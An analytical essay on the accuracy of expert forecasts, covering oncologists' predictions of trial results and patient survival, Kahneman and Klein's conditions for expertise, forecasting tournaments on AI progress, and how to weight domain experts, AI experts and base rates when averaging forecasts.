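The scoring was strict, since a trial that finished a week late or one patient short counted as a miss. But the leaders could have allowed for this in their forecasts. Someone who knew nothing about any particular trial and gave each one about a 27% chance, the usual rate of finishing on time, would have scored 0.14 on the last row.

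The AUC (area under the curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful trial had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. So when trial leaders forecast whether there would be a significant benefit, the leader of the successful trial was the more confident in about three out of four such pairs.

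Forecasts can have a good AUC and a Brier score no better than always saying 50%, which scores 0.25. Suppose that trial leaders give 90% to ten trials, of which six succeed, and 50% to ten others, of which two succeed. They rank the two groups correctly, and their AUC is 0.71. But their Brier score is 0.29, because the forecasts for both groups are 30 points too high. Subtracting 30 points from every forecast, which requires no new information about any individual trial, improves the Brier score to 0.20 and leaves the AUC unchanged.

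This is the best evidence that experts rank better than they calibrate, but it has limits. Only one in six of the leaders replied, and only 12 of the 104 trials with a known main result were in cancer. Each leader forecast one trial, so the AUC doesn't show that any of them could rank several.

In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 specialists in lung, bowel, and urinary or genital cancers to estimate the chances of success of five current randomised trials in their own speciality. The oncologists' average forecast was 34%, close to the 40% of trials that succeeded, but they could hardly tell the successes from the failures (their AUC was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance). Their mean Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.19 scored by a formula based on past success rates. Averaging the oncologists' forecasts improved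 their Brier score to 0.25 but did not rank the trials any better.

The study covered only 15 trials, five in each of three specialities, and about six succeeded. With so few trials, pure guessing could easily produce an AUC anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, so the study is weak evidence that oncologists cannot rank trials. Kimmelman said in The ASCO Post's *Ethical Considerations Before Launching a Clinical Cancer Trial* that better incentives for accuracy might have changed the results, and that his group had another study in which oncologists showed "surprisingly high skill".

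He was probably referring to work that Doussau, Kane and colleagues later published in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (2023). They collected 1,217 forecasts on 25 trials from 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma. The AUC was 0.70 in one half of the sample and 0.73 in the other, and the Brier scores were 0.22 and 0.21. The forecasts were well calibrated but only slightly better than always saying 50%, which would give a Brier score of 0.25. The results may differ from the earlier study's because leukaemia doctors see sooner than most whether a treatment is working, or because this study covered more trials.

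Randomised cancer trials are also an unfairly hard test of oncologists' forecasting. Kimmelman explained to the magazine that doctors may ethically assign patients to treatments at random only if experts are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. Large trials therefore leave out drugs that all oncologists expect to fail and drugs that they all know work. An AUC of 0.7 on the remaining cases suggests that oncologists would score higher across all the drug ideas they come across, including the hopeless ones they reject at once.

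Much of the optimism seems to come from having a stake in the result. Trial leaders overestimated their own trials, while the 137 oncologists, most of whom presumably had no part in the trials they judged, slightly underestimated them. *Effect sizes in ongoing randomized controlled critical care trials* reports that intensive-care clinicians were realistic too. Their forecasts broadly matched the low success rate in their field, where 5% to 18% of trials that measured deaths had found a benefit. But a stake can't be the whole explanation, because cancer researchers were also much too optimistic about mouse experiments far from their own work.

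### How long patients will live

Oncologists far more often forecast survival, when a patient asks how long they have left. *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues, 2005) studied 11 oncologists in Sydney and 102 of their patients with incurable cancer. For each patient, the oncologist estimated how long 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would live.

The oncologists' estimates of how long patients would live were well calibrated. Half the patients outlived the middle estimate, and 10% died before the time by which the oncologist expected 10% to have died. 17% outlived the time the oncologist expected 10% to outlive, which is slightly too many. But only 29% of the middle estimates were within a third above or below the patient's actual survival time, and they were too long about as often as they were too short.

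Most of this imprecision probably comes from the disease itself. The patients' survival times closely followed an exponential curve, in which the same fraction of the remaining patients dies in each period. If each patient's prospects followed such a curve, an oncologist who knew the exact median for every patient would still come within a third of the true survival time only about 24% of the time. Better tests might narrow the range for some patients, but the oncologists could hardly have been more precise with what they knew. Stockler and colleagues therefore advise doctors to give patients a range, from half to double the middle estimate. In their sample, 61% of patients died within that range.

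The oncologists had recorded estimates for only half of the eligible patients, and they may have skipped the difficult ones. But a later study, *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2022), got similar results. It followed 200 South Korean patients whose median survival was 7.6 months. Eight oncologists came within a third of the true survival time for 33.5% of the patients. They were better at ranking patients by their risk of dying within 12, 24, 36 or 48 weeks, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.83.

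The oncologists underestimated survival almost twice as often as they overestimated it, though the study's design exaggerated this difference. The study included only patients whom the oncologists expected to live less than a year, so anyone who lived much longer counted as an underestimate. It excluded patients who were expected to live longer but died early, whose estimates would have been too long.

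The oncologists were no more accurate when they were more confident. They were right 35% of the time when they were 40 to 60% confident, and 31% of the time when they were at least 70% confident. If even someone who knew the median exactly would be right only a quarter of the time, then correct predictions are largely luck, and the oncologists had little way to tell which of theirs would be right.

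Doctors in other situations do less well. Stockler and colleagues describe an earlier study of 468 hospice patients, with a median survival of 24 days, in which 63% of doctors' survival estimates were too optimistic. Many of those doctors were not cancer specialists. *Long-term risk prediction after major lower limb amputation* found that surgeons and anaesthetists overestimated patients' risk of dying within a year of losing a leg, especially for the patients they thought most likely to die. Their AUC, which measures how well they ranked patients by risk, was 0.715. Like the trial leaders, they were better at ranking than at calibration.

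### When experience produces good judgement

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the standard explanation of why experience makes some experts reliable and leaves others confident but unreliable. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose rapid decisions were often right.

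Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for skilled judgment. The environment has to be regular, so that the signs an expert can see have a stable connection with what happens next, and the expert needs long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where a good player knows the odds but loses many hands. Estimating survival seems similarly uncertain. Kahneman and Klein also warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold, and that people can be skilled at one part of their job and unskilled at another.

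Political forecasting meets neither condition well. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did little better than guessing and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists on a country were hardly more accurate about it than well-informed outsiders, and the most famous experts tended to be less accurate than the others. Events that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. Experts who drew on many ideas and often revised them did better than those who explained everything by one big theory.

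Several of the biomedical results fit this account. An oncologist learns whether dozens of patients a year survive, usually within months of estimating their prognosis. The oncologist may see results from a few relevant trials a year, long after forming an opinion about the drug. Researchers get almost no feedback on their forecasts about mouse experiments, because scientists rarely publish direct repeats, according to *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* (Errington, Iorns and colleagues, 2014). Forecast accuracy falls in roughly the same order, from patient survival to trial results to mouse experiments.

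By Kahneman and Klein's account, whether a trial will finish on time should be one of the easier things for its leaders to forecast, because trials run late for familiar reasons and anyone who has led one knows whether it finished on time. Yet the leaders were worse at this than at predicting whether the treatment would work. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. They treat each new project as a special case and don't compare it with the last one. Having promised a date to a funder probably makes these forecasts worse.

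Doctors can also misjudge how often something happens in their daily work. Heong, Ananda and colleagues (2010), in *Guesstimates are not good enough for determining what is happening*, asked seven Melbourne oncologists how often they used the drug irinotecan for advanced bowel cancer, and compared the answers with records of 604 patients. The oncologists overestimated their use of the drug.

Doussau and colleagues tested whether feedback helps by randomly choosing some of their 148 specialists to forecast five recently finished trials and then telling them how accurate they had been. This training made no detectable difference to later forecasts. That is evidence against the idea that a little feedback is enough, but Kahneman and Klein had much longer practice in mind. The study could also have missed a modest gain. In Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, about an hour of training, which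 included how to use base rates, improved scores by roughly 10%. Doussau and colleagues' result, 0.21 against 0.22, is compatible with an improvement of that size.

Frequent feedback over a longer period may improve accuracy more. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* scored experts who repeatedly forecast the number of new US cases in the coming week. The typical expert did worse than a benchmark with no skill in the first five surveys, but better in seven of the last eight. The researchers changed how they asked for forecasts during the surveys, so practice may explain only part of the improvement.

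Errors in ranking and errors in the overall level of forecasts seem to have different causes. Experts rank better when the signs are informative and they see many outcomes. The overall level depends more on whether forecasters compare their case with past ones and whether they want it to succeed. This would explain why the trial leaders ranked fairly well but gave inflated numbers, while the 137 oncologists had the right average but little success at ranking. This explanation is a guess based on a handful of studies with different questions and forecasters.

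### Whether experts know what they can predict

Experts' forecasts would be much more useful if the experts could tell which ones to trust. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can, using 405 questions, half of them about biology, drawn from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Experts in the relevant subfield read how an experiment was set up and predicted its result. They were right about 20% of the time. Random guessing would have been right a little over 10% of the time, since two fifths of the questions offered three or four possible answers and the rest were open-ended.

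The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated lowest and about 80% of the time on those they rated highest. This is impressive, but they can have given the top rating for no more than about a fifth of their answers, because they were right only 20% of the time overall. AI models released up to late 2025 scored between 14 and 26%, and their own ratings were almost unrelated to whether their answers were right. Developers have since released much stronger models.

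The result seems to contradict the study of mouse experiments, where the more confident researchers did worse. The difference is probably due to the questions. Some questions in *SciPredict* followed from well-established principles and others were almost impossible to answer, so experts could tell them apart. The mouse experiments all came from recent papers in prominent journals that made surprising claims, and every repeat that had produced results had failed. The more confident researchers may have known the published literature better, and that literature was too optimistic.

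### An error in the other direction

Experts are not always too hopeful. In late June 2020, Kimmelman's group surveyed 28 vaccine specialists, mostly academics in Canada and the United States. They had an average of 25 years' experience. The McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion* gives their average answers about a COVID-19 vaccine in North America.

| Milestone | Best guess | Soonest | What happened |
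|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with at least 5,000 people reports | March 2021 | December 2020 | November 2020 |
| People at highest risk can get a vaccine | March or April 2021 | February 2021 | December 2020 |
| The general public can get a vaccine | September or October 2021 | June 2021 | April 2021 |

All three milestones came before the specialists' average estimate of the earliest possible date. The specialists also gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show that its vaccine worked. US officials, who had reasons to sound optimistic, promised that a vaccine would be ready in early 2021, which was closer to the actual date.

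The specialists already expected much faster progress than with earlier vaccines, but they had learned what was normal when companies ran trial phases one at a time and built factories only after a vaccine succeeded. In 2020 governments paid for factories in advance, companies overlapped the phases, and the fast-spreading virus shortened the trials. So the specialists had learned from an environment that was no longer regular in Kahneman and Klein's sense. The survey covered only 28 people and one unusual event, and its three misses are nearly a single miss because each milestone depended on the one before it.

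## How accurately experts predicted what AI would do in science

The vaccine specialists of 2020 were too cautious because conditions had changed since they formed their expectations. AI is changing conditions in many sciences at once, so experts may be too cautious about AI for the same reason. Several groups have forecast what AI would do by specific dates, and enough time has passed to score some of those forecasts.

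### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments) answered 172 questions, mostly about dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. By 2025 the Institute knew the answers to 38 of them.

AI experts and superforecasters predicted when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2035. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

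The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to this result and three others. Its "domain experts" on these questions specialised in AI, not mathematics.

| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
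| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these predictions give the AI experts an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, both much worse than always forecasting 50%. But the four errors are not independent, because the same improvement in language models produced all four results. The participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out.

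The AI experts predicted progress in AI more accurately than the superforecasters did, but across all 38 questions specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, and on green technology their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million.

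Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecast, but it did not beat the trend formula. The formulas had an advantage because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

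The year of the Olympiad gold depended partly on luck. Both systems scored 35 points, which was that year's cutoff for gold. *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the 2025 contest had one extremely hard problem, which the systems failed, and five easy or medium ones. With two hard problems, they would probably have missed gold. The essay concludes that the medal was a small step for systems that could already do such problems fairly well. That is a good reason not to read much into one medal, but a different mix of problems might have moved the date by only a year, not by five or ten.

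### The Millennium Prize forecasts

The Institute later set up a panel that answers new questions roughly once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts as computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The panel did not recruit mathematicians as a group, so its answers to mathematical questions mostly reflect the views of people who work on AI or its effects.

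In August and September 2025, the Institute asked 277 of these experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000 for each of these seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. The table combines the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) with the forecasts of one superforecaster, Dan Mayland, who explained his reasoning in the Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

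| Forecaster | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Most doubtful quarter of experts | | 10% or less | 30% or less |
| Most hopeful quarter of experts | | 50% or more | 81% or more |
| Dan Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

The superforecasters as a group agreed almost exactly with the experts about 2030.

On 8 September 2026, just under a year after the survey closed, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with a smooth flow speeding up without limit at some point. The AI proved that they can, and OpenAI released the proof along with a version in Lean. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

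The rules for deciding whether a problem has been solved make it hard to judge how badly the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, and the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication, so it can't accept the Navier–Stokes proof before September 2028. The correct answer for 2027 will therefore be no, and the experts' 10% forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.01, where 0 is perfect.

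Mayland went down to 2% because he had read this rule. For the Clay Institute to accept a proof by the end of 2027, somebody had to publish one by the end of 2025, within four months of the survey. The median expert's 10% is too high for that, so many experts had probably overlooked the rule and estimated the chance that AI would solve a problem by 2027. If so, they gave a 10% chance to something that happened within a year, and that forecast would score 0.81.

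The forecasts for 2030 may be wrong for a similar reason. If the Clay Institute accepts the proof by then, the median expert will score 0.64 and Mayland 0.36. But Clay took more than seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and the same delay would last until 2033. Clay may also hesitate because the proof relies on a smooth outside force on the fluid. The official problem allows this, but Scientific American reports that many experts had imagined the problem without it, and some may call the solution a loophole.

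Mayland relied on evidence that the other forecasters could also have used. He looked for a base rate and found that the problems had been open for about a century on average, with one solved, which suggested slow progress. He then gave most weight to a statement from January 2025, when Demis Hassabis said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later suggested it was Navier–Stokes. Mayland leaned towards treating the statement as a serious forecast rather than company hype, while many of the doubters on the panel ignored it or dismissed it as publicity. Hassabis was right about the problem and wrong by about two months on the date, although OpenAI solved it instead of DeepMind.

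### What one resolved question can show

A single result is weak evidence about calibration, since even a well-calibrated expert's 10% forecasts sometimes come true. It is better evidence for comparing forecasters. If you trusted two experts equally, and one gave a problem a 50% chance of being solved by 2030 while the other gave it 10%, a solution by then should lead you to favour the first by five to one. That is a substantial change, but one equally strong result in the second expert's favour would cancel it.

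The result also lets us check some of the reasons people gave, which may be more useful than scoring their forecasts. Some doubters on the panel thought that language models could not do such work and that it would take entirely new kinds of AI. OpenAI's system seems to have been a stronger version of the existing kind, with up to 10,000 agents that exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Those doubters were therefore wrong about the kind of AI needed as well as the date. Others had argued only that the problems are very hard and that one solution in 25 years is a low base rate, and they may have been unlucky.

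No result in mathematics can test the same experts' forecasts about drugs or hospitals, which depend on different things.

The panel has since raised its expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts from summer 2025 with those made in April and May 2026, before the proof. On a ten-point scale of a technology's importance to society, where electricity is an 8, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. The 2026 survey did not include the Millennium question.

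The panel repeatedly underestimated short-term progress on tests. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test was small, though. By one reader's calculation, 33% meant five problems out of 15.

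### Forecasters who were about right

The 421 participants in a survey for 2025 by the group AI Digest did much better. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what had happened by the end of the year.

| Measure | At the time of forecasting | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
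| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Most of the participants were junior AI professionals who had found the survey through social media or a newsletter. Half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Participants who expected this to happen later were about as accurate, so the early expectations do not explain the group's accuracy.

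The participants had easier questions than the 2022 forecasters, because they were looking one year ahead and could extend a recent trend. Some also knew that OpenAI had announced in December 2024 that its o3 model scored about 24% on FrontierMath, so they had to predict a rise from 24% to 40%, not from 2%. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, many participants apparently didn't extend the trend. The published figure is also the median of the whole group, which, as in 2022, was much more accurate than a typical member's forecast.

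The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects outside the tests. Revenue was almost double their forecast, while the share of Americans who named computers or technology as the country's biggest problem was about a third of what they expected. The survey is good evidence that informed people can forecast test scores a year ahead, but weak evidence that they can forecast the consequences.

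### Scientists' expectations in their own fields

Domain experts rarely publish dated forecasts about AI, so most of the evidence comes from their remarks to journalists. John Moult, who co-founded the CASP contest for predicting protein shapes, said after AlphaFold's success in 2020 that he had never thought he would see it in his lifetime. This is weak evidence of what he would have forecast beforehand, and people exaggerate how surprised they were by good news. But he had watched every contest since 1994, and progress on the hardest proteins was slow for much of that time.

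By 2018, the contest's own scores gave a better forecast. Anyone who expected the 19-point rise from 2016 to 2018 to repeat would have predicted a score of 78 for the hardest proteins in 2020, fairly close to the actual 87. Some specialists had noticed the change, including Mohammed AlQuraishi, who worked on the same problem at Harvard and wrote after the 2018 contest that the field had advanced about twice as fast as usual.

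Mathematicians made similar statements much closer to the event. In June 2025 Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Institute, said we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the Millennium problems. AI solved one 15 months later. A specialist on the Institute's panel that summer wrote that AI could get new results with known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy.

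These statements may have been fair descriptions of what AI could do at the time. They failed as forecasts because the difficulty of a problem doesn't show how long AI will take to solve it, and nobody, including the people who built the systems, could see how quickly they would improve. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set its new model to work on all six open Millennium problems. The model solved one, and OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said afterwards, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

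Experts may be better at judging which answer is true than when someone will prove it. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, is one of the few to have published probabilities. In a 2019 essay he gave 70% to the Exponential Time Hypothesis and only 25% to its stronger version, even though both were standard assumptions in his field. The stronger version holds that no method stays much faster than trying every combination as the number of variables allowed in each condition grows beyond three. OpenAI's AI refuted both in October 2026. Williams's squared errors were 0.49 for the hypothesis itself and 0.06 for the stronger version, an average slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have got by always saying 50%.

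Biologists have underestimated AI too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. Most predicted 2030 or later, but AI reached that level in early 2025.

### AI experts in medicine

In medicine, AI experts have often made the opposite mistake. In 2011 IBM's Watson system beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the company set out to turn it into a medical adviser. IBM and a partner expected to sell their first products within 18 to 24 months, and did, but the products disappointed. MD Anderson, a large cancer hospital in Texas, announced in 2013 that it would use Watson in its mission to eradicate cancer. It spent about $62 million and shelved the project without using it to treat patients. In 2022 IBM sold much of its health data business. Someone who had forecast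 only the date of the first product would have scored well, so it matters a lot which event forecasters choose to predict.

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a Toronto audience in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. By 2025, the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

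Hinton had combined a forecast about reading images with one about jobs, and the first was much closer to the truth. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading. But radiologists also talk to doctors, choose scans, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis, and hospitals order more scans as reading becomes cheaper. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

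Hassabis was off by about two months when he forecast a solution to a Millennium problem, but Isomorphic Labs missed his forecast that it would have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of 2025. He knew a great deal about both projects and had the same reasons to sound hopeful. Chemists have to make and test a drug before a trial can begin, while a proof needs only a computer to check it. However, this is a single pair of forecasts, and a drug company can be late for many reasons.

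AI experts have also overestimated progress outside medicine. By September 2026, the website AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts and judged that one, Olympiad gold by 2025, had come true. The four that failed were Hinton's, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so the low success rate is weak evidence about AI experts in general.

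Early AI researchers were far too optimistic even about mathematics, where a proof is easy to check. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997. The theorem took longer, unless one counts proofs in which people supplied the ideas and computers only did the checking.

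### Do experts always underestimate exponential technologies?

In June 2026, someone replied to Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing, that experts always underestimate exponential technologies. This is a common argument, and there is evidence for it. Besides AI, the usual example is solar power. For years the International Energy Agency forecast that the number of panels installed each year would level off, but it kept rising.

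But experts do not always underestimate how fast a technology will grow. People usually call a technology exponential only after it has grown that way for years, so the examples leave out the technologies that stalled. A fair test has to choose the technologies beforehand, as the 2022 tournament did. Its participants underestimated AI, but they expected carbon dioxide capture from the air to grow at least thirtyfold in about two years, and it hardly grew. Andrew von Eschenbach made a worse mistake in 2003, when he expected cancer deaths to end by 2015 because he believed that knowledge was growing exponentially.

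Exponential change can also be slow. The US cancer death rate has fallen by a roughly constant percentage each year since 1991, which is exponential decline, but at 1.3% a year it takes 53 years to halve. The argument applies to cancer only if the rapid growth in what AI can do speeds up that decline, which Doudna's side doubts.

Since 2018, forecasters of every kind have tended to underestimate how quickly AI would pass difficult tests with clear scores, in biology as well as mathematics. The largest overestimates have been about what people would do with AI, such as replacing radiologists or treating cancer patients on a computer's advice. AI companies' revenue is an important exception. It depends on people using AI, yet even enthusiasts guessed half the true figure. Hospitals adopt AI more slowly because they need evidence, approval and someone to take responsibility when the system is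 wrong, whereas customers can start paying for a chatbot the day they hear of it.

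## How much weight to give domain experts

Suppose a charitable foundation wants to know whether the US cancer mortality rate will halve by 2036, so it can plan its grants. The oncologists it consults say 5%, and the AI researchers say 60%. A staff member looks up how often deaths from a major disease have halved in ten years and gets a base rate of 10%. These figures are invented, and the base rate is generous, because US cancer mortality has never fallen nearly that fast. But it is common to need a single number from two groups that disagree widely and each know things the other doesn't.

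### Trusting one group

The foundation could simply believe the oncologists. They know how trials go wrong and how slowly hospitals change, which outsiders tend to forget. The specialists who objected to past forecasts of when cancer would be cured were also mostly right. And someone who has studied cancer for a month can easily fall for an argument that any oncologist could refute.

An oncologist has no special insight into how capable AI will be in 2031, and the forecast depends heavily on that. Oncologists formed their sense of normal progress while AI contributed little, much as the vaccine specialists of 2020 had formed theirs from slower vaccine programmes. "Domain expert" also covers people who know quite different things. Surgeons, molecular biologists and trial statisticians all work on cancer, but mainly epidemiologists study what changes a national death rate.

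AI researchers have the better record of predicting what AI will be able to do, and some of them work with models that the public has not seen, so their 60% estimate may reflect information that nobody else has. They have been much worse at predicting what happens when AI reaches hospitals, as with Watson and the radiologists, and the estimate depends on both predictions.

People often discount AI experts now because the first AI researchers were overoptimistic. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, checked the original sources to see how good a reason this is. Some founders of the field did expect human-level machines within a few decades. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by about 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to around 1994.

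But some famous quotations are poor evidence. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". James Watson later denied the remark attributed to him about Judah Folkman. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep the jobs that involve handling rough and irregular surroundings.

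Other experts were less optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected systems with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take longer. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that tasks such as recognising patterns might need a different type of computer. At the same event, John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, argued with Minsky and another optimist and said he was "not at all converted". Most AI researchers became cautious after about 1973, so a forecaster can't correct what they say today by subtracting a constant bias based on their early overoptimism.

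Muehlhauser thinks he might have shared the excitement if he had studied the field for fewer than 15 hours and talked mostly to optimists. With more than 40 hours of study, he thinks he would probably have reached views close to those of Shannon and Pierce. He can't be sure, because he already knew the outcome.

For the foundation, this is a reason to ask a broad sample of AI researchers rather than take the 60% from the ones in the news. It is also a warning against relying on credentials alone. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, published a critique of AI in 1965 that Muehlhauser judges largely correct, and AI scientists hardly responded to it. A rule that gave weight only to people in the field would have excluded both Dreyfus and Mortimer Taube, a librarian whose case against machine intelligence Muehlhauser found unconvincing. The only way to judge which of them had the better argument was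 to read both.

### Starting from the base rate

The staff member's 10% has the advantage that nobody's hopes influenced it. A formula based on past success rates was more accurate than the oncologists who forecast trials, and simple trend formulas were more accurate than individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament.

However, the AI forecasts are entirely about something new, which a base rate contains no information about. The base rate also depends on which past cases the staff member counts. She gets zero if she looks only at the overall US cancer rate, but far more than 10% if she looks at infections after a good vaccine arrived.

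A forecaster therefore has to adjust the base rate, and how far is again a matter of judgement. It helps to decide in advance what evidence would change the number, and by how much. Suppose the foundation agrees now that the share of cancer drugs that succeed in trials is four times as likely to double by 2030 if mortality is on course to halve as if it isn't. If the share doubles, the odds that mortality will halve rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. The factor of four is a guess, but people can argue about it before anyone knows the result, and nobody can choose it afterwards to suit a conclusion.

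### Averaging the answers

Averaging forecasts has a good record because errors in opposite directions cancel. But the result depends on who is asked. Nine AI researchers and one oncologist will give a very different average from nine oncologists and one AI researcher. Nine researchers at the same few companies also read the same papers and use the same models, so their forecasts aren't nine independent pieces of evidence.

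An average forecast also hides disagreement. In Murphy and colleagues' panel, about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from the uncertainty that individual experts expressed. Someone who consulted a single expert would miss the disagreement and think the question much more settled than it is.

The foundation can give each source a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) treats the weight as a measure of the expert's quality and describes the two standard ways to combine the forecasts. One is to average the probabilities. The other is to average the log-odds, which for a probability p are

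log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

An event with a 50% chance has log-odds of zero, likelier events have positive log-odds, and less likely ones have negative log-odds. The foundation's three invented figures become:

| Source | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 5% | 1:19 | −2.94 |
| AI experts | 60% | 3:2 | 0.41 |
| Base rate | 10% | 1:9 | −2.20 |

Suppose the foundation trusts the domain experts most and chooses weights of 0.5 for them, 0.2 for the AI experts and 0.3 for the base rate. The weighted average is

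0.5 × (−2.94) + 0.2 × 0.41 + 0.3 × (−2.20) = −2.05

To turn this back into a probability, it raises e to the power −2.05, which gives odds of 0.13, and divides those odds by 1.13 to get about 11%. The next table shows the results for other weights and for plain averages of the probabilities.

| Weights (domain experts, AI experts, base rate) | Average of log-odds | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
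| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 11% | 17.5% |
| One third each | 17% | 25% |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 26% | 34% |

Swapping the two expert groups' weights raises the answer by about 15 points, roughly twice as much as changing the averaging method does. Weights also seem to matter more than the averaging method in real forecasts. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, averaging log-odds gave a Brier score of 0.130 and averaging probabilities gave 0.138 (lower is better). Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved these scores to 0.116 and 0.122.

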